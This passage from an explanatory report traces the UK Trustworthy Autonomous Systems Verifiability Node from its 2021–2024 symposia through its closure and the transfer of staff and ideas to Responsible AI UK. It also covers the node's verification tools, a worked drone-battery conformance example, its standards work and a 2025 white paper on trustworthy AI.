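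The absence is a little surprising, because parts of the response are close to the node's subject. It recommends ongoing monitoring and independent assurance, so that people harmed by AI do not have to rely on bringing individual complaints. It also describes a system for detecting welfare fraud in Rotterdam that reportedly singled out people who could not speak Dutch, although its developer said it upheld equality. The response concludes that ethical commitments are not enough and that auditing and testing are essential. Regulators, who would do the checking, said at a Hub workshop in May 2023 that they did not have enough technical experts.

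### From the All Hands Meetings to Austin

The All Hands Meeting that included the specification workshop ran from 14 to 16 September 2021. According to TAS-S's *TAS All Hands Meeting*, all the nodes contributed, and the meeting included informal question-and-answer sessions with node leaders and advice on funding for junior researchers. The 2022 meeting seems to have no public programme or report, so the Verifiability Node's part in it is unknown.

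The Hub held the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems at Heriot-Watt University, near Edinburgh, on 11 and 12 July 2023. The pandemic had prevented the Hub and nodes from gathering the research community earlier, according to the Functionality Node's *TAS community gathers for our first International Symposium*. The day before the symposium opened, the programme's four responsibility teams met in Edinburgh to compare early findings. They then issued a joint statement, the *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*.

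The bibliography site researchr lists more than 50 papers and abstracts in the symposium's proceedings. Genovefa Kefalidou is the only one of the 11 members of the Verifiability Node's management board listed as an author. Some of the node's junior researchers, who were not on the board, may have contributed to other papers.

Kefalidou co-wrote *Implementing Responsible Research Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards in a Project Investigating Instantaneous Trust* with nine others (Weerawardhana, Lisinska and colleagues, 2023). The paper is about research practice, not verification. The Hub funded the project and developed the cards, which prompt researchers to think about the wider effects of their work. The group used the cards in discussions with its industry partners, and concluded that a project should return to such questions repeatedly as it develops. This paper is the clearest link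 between the node and the Hub among the work at the symposium.

Some papers that sound closer to the node's work had no author from its board. Moreau and six others wrote about "verifiably safe and trusted" systems of people and AI. Radu Calinescu, leader of the Resilience Node, and four co-authors wrote about robots that help people dress.

The programme presented its results at a showcase in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. The schedule in the TAS Hub's brochure, *TAS Showcase 2024*, includes Calinescu, Ramamoorthy and Kerstin Eder, a Bristol co-author of the roadmap, but nobody from the Verifiability Node's board. The node was probably in the exhibition, though. Booth 19, "Verified Autonomy", offered "a unifying framework to quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems", which is almost exactly the node's stated aim. The brochure credits booth 15 to the Security Node but does not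 name the exhibitor at booth 19, or the projects behind two other booths on responsibility for autonomous systems.

The Hub organised the second symposium, held in Austin, Texas, from 16 to 18 September 2024, with Good Systems, a research programme on ethical AI at the University of Texas. ISPR's *Call* (2024) lists a general chair from each: Liz Dowthwaite of the Hub's Nottingham team and Justin Hart of Good Systems. Hart had co-written two papers for the Edinburgh symposium. At least one paper in Austin came from people who had worked on the Hub's practice cards. In it, Virginia Portillo and colleagues proposed that research projects publish "responsibility statements" to record their commitments, as Horizon's *EFRESH Output* describes. The Verifiability Node's 42-month term had ended in April, and it is unclear whether any of its members published at the symposium.

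## What carried over after 2024

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a newer UKRI programme, continued the Hub's work of bringing researchers, companies and policymakers together, and several of the Hub's leaders helped run it. RAi UK did not renew the Verifiability Node's grant, and none of the node's investigators joined its leadership. The node's methods have continued mainly in the research groups that contributed them.

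### How the nodes closed

The nodes ended at slightly different times in 2024. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, a project page from the Nottingham research institute Horizon, gives 20 April as the end of the Governance and Regulation Node. The Verifiability Node's 42 months would have run out on 30 April, though its exact closing date is unclear. For the Security Node, Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* gives 30 April, but Lancaster University's *TAS-S Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node* gives 31 October. The Security Node's final report (TAS-S, 2024) came out in October, which fits either date. The Hub continued into the summer, and King's College London lists 31 August as the end of its own part.

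The TAS Functionality Node, like the Verifiability Node, worked on verification. In a farewell message, it listed new approaches to the formal verification of robot swarms among its results and concluded that when a system can change its functions, people have to rethink how they specify, verify and regulate it.

### Responsible AI UK

RAi UK started on 1 May 2023, a year before the Verifiability Node's term was due to end. UKRI first announced £31 million for it, but *Vision to Reality*, RAi UK's annual report for 2023–24, puts the investment at £35 million. Sarvapali Ramchurn became chief executive of RAi UK while still directing the TAS Hub.

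The TAS programme studied autonomous systems, but RAi UK covers AI in general. After more than 20 roundtables across the four nations of the UK, it chose three research themes: the responsible use of AI in organisations and the economy, reducing AI's harms while maximising its benefits, and international law and governance. It then funded projects through a series of calls.

| Call | Opened | Projects began | Purpose |
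| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact Accelerator | July 2023 | December 2023 | Turn existing research into toolkits, standards and products |
| International Partnerships | July 2023 | February 2024 | Work with similar programmes abroad |
| Keystone Projects | November 2023 | May 2024 | Carry out the programme's foundational research |
| Skills | April 2024 | September 2024 | Develop courses and toolkits for the workforce |

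The Keystone Projects began just as the Verifiability Node's term ended, but they cover different subjects. One deals with the limitations of large language models in medical and social settings, another with ways for the public to help audit AI for harm, and a third with police use of probabilistic AI. The programme still includes work on robots, such as a project on robot autonomy in public places that is listed under transport.

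Like the Hub, RAi UK funds other people's projects, runs events and responds to government consultations. But it has no nodes to coordinate, so it has no equivalent of the Verifiability Node.

By August 2025, its researchers had reported 157 publications, 36 influences on policy and £1.9 million in further funding, according to RAi UK (2025). The same annual report estimates total further funding at £3 million or more. The newer grants include enterprise fellowships for people turning research into products, with projects ranging from predicting dementia to processing bananas. In October 2025, one of its researchers, Sarah Kiden, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights.

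RAi UK held its annual All-Hands Meeting in November 2025 and lists a set of AI and robotics research awards for 2026. It also planned trials of responsible AI in health care and an All-Hands Meeting on AI in critical national infrastructure for 2026. It was looking "to 2026 and beyond", but it is unclear when its funding ends.

### A different kind of symposium

There is no sign of another TAS symposium after the one in Austin in September 2024. A new national event, the UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS), has some of the same organisers but a different purpose. The first took place at Northumbria University on 8 and 9 September 2025.

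The TAS symposium was an international conference on one subject. UKAIRS's *Call for contributions* invited work on any aspect of AI, but only from people directly funded by a UKRI project since June 2022. The call lists the TAS programme among investments totalling more than £300 million. Members of the Verifiability Node would therefore have been eligible, and they could have submitted papers already published elsewhere. The organisers wanted to bring together people from across UKRI's AI research who work on similar problems but rarely meet, as the Hub had done for the TAS nodes.

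Autonomous systems remained a small topic in their own right. UKAIRS's home page, *UK AI Research Symposium*, invited researchers to submit to a journal special issue on trustworthy AI and autonomous systems, due in mid-2026.

The second symposium was scheduled for 24 and 25 November 2026 in Edinburgh. Its hosts were the Generative AI Laboratory and the APRIL AI Hub, another UKRI-funded centre. RAi UK was again involved, but as one of several organisers alongside UKRI, the national AI hubs and the doctoral training centres (APRIL AI Hub, *UKAIRS 2026*, 2026).

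### Who moved to RAi UK

The first annual report introduces 16 leaders. Three list a post at the TAS Hub in their biographies: Ramchurn, its director; Joel Fischer, its research director; and Kate Devlin, its director of advocacy and engagement. At least two more had worked with the Hub or a node. Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon who leads RAi UK's work on health, had been on the Hub team at King's. Derek McAuley, who chairs special projects, had been on the Security Node's Hub Liaison team. Some staff moved too, including Angela Westley, who had managed the Hub's operations and now manages RAi UK's.

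None of the 16 was among the 11 investigators who wrote the Verifiability Node's overview article. Eleven of the 16 came from Southampton, Nottingham and King's, the three universities that had run the Hub. The other five came from Cambridge, Swansea, Glasgow, Belfast and University College London. King's is the only one of the node's six universities represented. The 15 early-career researchers in the report all come from the Hub's universities, and none was a node investigator either.

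Four of RAi UK's leaders work at King's, but this is not a link to the node. Two had been on the Hub's team, and the other two, Sana Khareghani and Caitlin Bentley, specialise in policy and AI education. Mousavi is not one of RAi UK's leaders. The leader whose field is closest to the node's is Muffy Calder, a professor of formal methods at Glasgow, who chairs the work on skills.

Two other connections are weaker. In July 2025, RAi UK appointed Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineer at the Open University, to chair its research. Nuseibeh, Mousavi and Ringert had all helped to write the specification roadmap. Nuseibeh wants RAi UK to contribute to "dependable and trusted AI engineering", which is closer to the node's subject than RAi UK's original themes were, but this is only a stated intention. The title of the node's 55th seminar also nearly matches the research interests of Nguyen Tan Viet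 Tuyen, an RAi UK researcher at Southampton, who may have been the speaker.

These comparisons cover only RAi UK's central researchers and the people who run it, so a node member could still be on the team of a project it funds.

### Tools, standards and the verified autonomy store

There is no sign that anyone has built the "verified autonomy store", the node's imagined app store for components that had passed verification. What the node did offer was a set of separate tools. An unofficial copy of the TAS Verifiability Node home page, apparently from 2023, lists four for download:

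- HyConf tests whether a physical system behaves like its model.
- RoboTool lets engineers draw and check designs for robot software, including in RoboChart.
- MCAPL is for building and checking software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and intentions.
- ROSMonitoring adds runtime monitors to robots that use ROS, a widely used collection of robot software.

The firefighting drone shows how far such tools could go towards a store. Suppose again that its model assumes the battery loses 5 percentage points in ten seconds of spraying, but an old battery loses 8. A common test of conformance allows a small error *τ* in time and a small error *ε* in value. If *x* is the battery level in the model and *y* the level measured on the drone, then for every time *t* there must be some time *t′* such that

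|*t* − *t′*| ≤ *τ* and |*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t′*)| ≤ *ε*,

and the same must hold with *x* and *y* exchanged. Let *τ* be 1 second and *ε* be 1 point. Starting from 21%, the model predicts 16% after ten seconds. Even at nine seconds the old battery is down to 13.8%, so the test fails and the engineer knows that the model is wrong.

Besides running this test, a store would need to identify which proofs had relied on the figure of 5 points, repeat them with a new figure, and withdraw the component if the proofs no longer held. With separate tools, an engineer has to make the connections between the test, the proofs and the component.

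The node had been working on a mathematical way to make them. In 2022, Mousavi and colleagues described using Unifying Theories of Programming, an approach that translates different notations into a common logic, and putting it into a proof tool called Isabelle/UTP. Each part of a system becomes a statement about values before and after a step. If *b* is the battery level at one reading and *b′* the level at the next, the battery model and the software's rule for continuing to spray become

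*b* − *b′* ≤ 5 and *b* ≥ 25.

Together they imply *b′* ≥ 20, which is the safety rule. A single proof can use both statements, even though the first comes from an electrical engineer and the second from a programmer. This is simple for two inequalities, but a store would also need it to work for learning components, human behaviour and every platform on which a component might run. In 2022 the node was still formalising some of its newer notations.

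Much of the work that continued after 2024 had also started before the node. The group behind MCAPL and ROSMonitoring had begun both at Liverpool before it moved to Manchester, and York researchers had helped to create RoboChart. The node gave these groups money and common case studies, but their work did not depend on the node continuing. In August 2025, for instance, York's RoboStar centre organised the robotics conference TAROS with colleagues at York and Leeds. Both universities had belonged to the node, but the conference announcement does not mention the node.

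SLEEC rules are the best example of a method still in use. The full account of the SLEEC language appeared in 2025, after the nodes' funding had ended, and the 2026 paper on norms for AI agents uses it. The Resilience Node was the main funder, so the Verifiability Node deserves only part of the credit.

Mousavi and colleagues report that the node also helped design two technical standards from the IEEE, an engineering body. P7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, and P7009 covers designing them to fail safely, as a drone does when it lands after losing its radio link. Michael Fisher, one of the node's deputy leaders, and seven others wrote a 2021 paper on how P7009 had developed. Standards can reach engineers who never read a research paper, but large committees write them, so it is hard to isolate what the node changed.

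### Lessons from TAS in the 2025 white paper

RAi UK's third policy white paper, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drew on a review of earlier projects, including TAS and France's Confiance.AI programme, and on a workshop in London on 8 April 2025. RAi UK wrote it with the European Trustworthy AI Association, a partner organisation that promotes trustworthy AI in industry.

They conclude that a lack of systematic specifications makes AI systems harder to verify and the results harder to trust, which supports the Verifiability Node's case. The roadmap's warehouse robot was a small example of this problem, because nobody had specified that walls stay still. The node had worked on this too, and one of its early results was RoboWorld, a language for describing the surroundings in which a robot is supposed to work.

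The white paper reports good progress with machine-learning systems that have a defined "operational design domain", the conditions they are meant to operate in. For a firefighting drone, the domain might be daylight, winds below 40 km/h and buildings of up to ten storeys. Testers can cover that range, and a monitor can raise an alarm if the drone leaves it. A general-purpose language model has no such boundary, since the same model might summarise a contract in the morning and answer medical questions in the afternoon. RAi UK and its partner therefore call for entirely new methods of verifying complex neural networks. They also want more automation, because current evaluations take too much manual work to keep up with the number of systems.

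According to the white paper, it was hard to get methods from TAS, Confiance.AI and a similar German project into large-scale industrial use because audits are expensive, smaller firms often lack the expertise, and many AI professionals see governance as a burden. This matches what is known of the Verifiability Node. Anyone could download its tools, but there is little evidence that companies adopted them. The white paper does not measure uptake, though, and only about four of the 46 people listed as workshop participants came from companies, so its account of why industry holds back relies heavily on researchers.

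None of the node's investigators wrote the white paper or took part in the workshop, but Amel Bennaceur of the Open University, another contributor to the specification roadmap, attended it.

The white paper treats the TAS Hub as a model worth copying and raises the question of how to create "a sustained, international equivalent" that would keep producing research and policy advice. It describes the European Trustworthy AI Association, which aims to coordinate research, industry and standards across countries, as one step in that direction. The association co-published the paper, so this is partly a judgement on its own work. The paper still presents a lasting international version of the Hub as something to be built.
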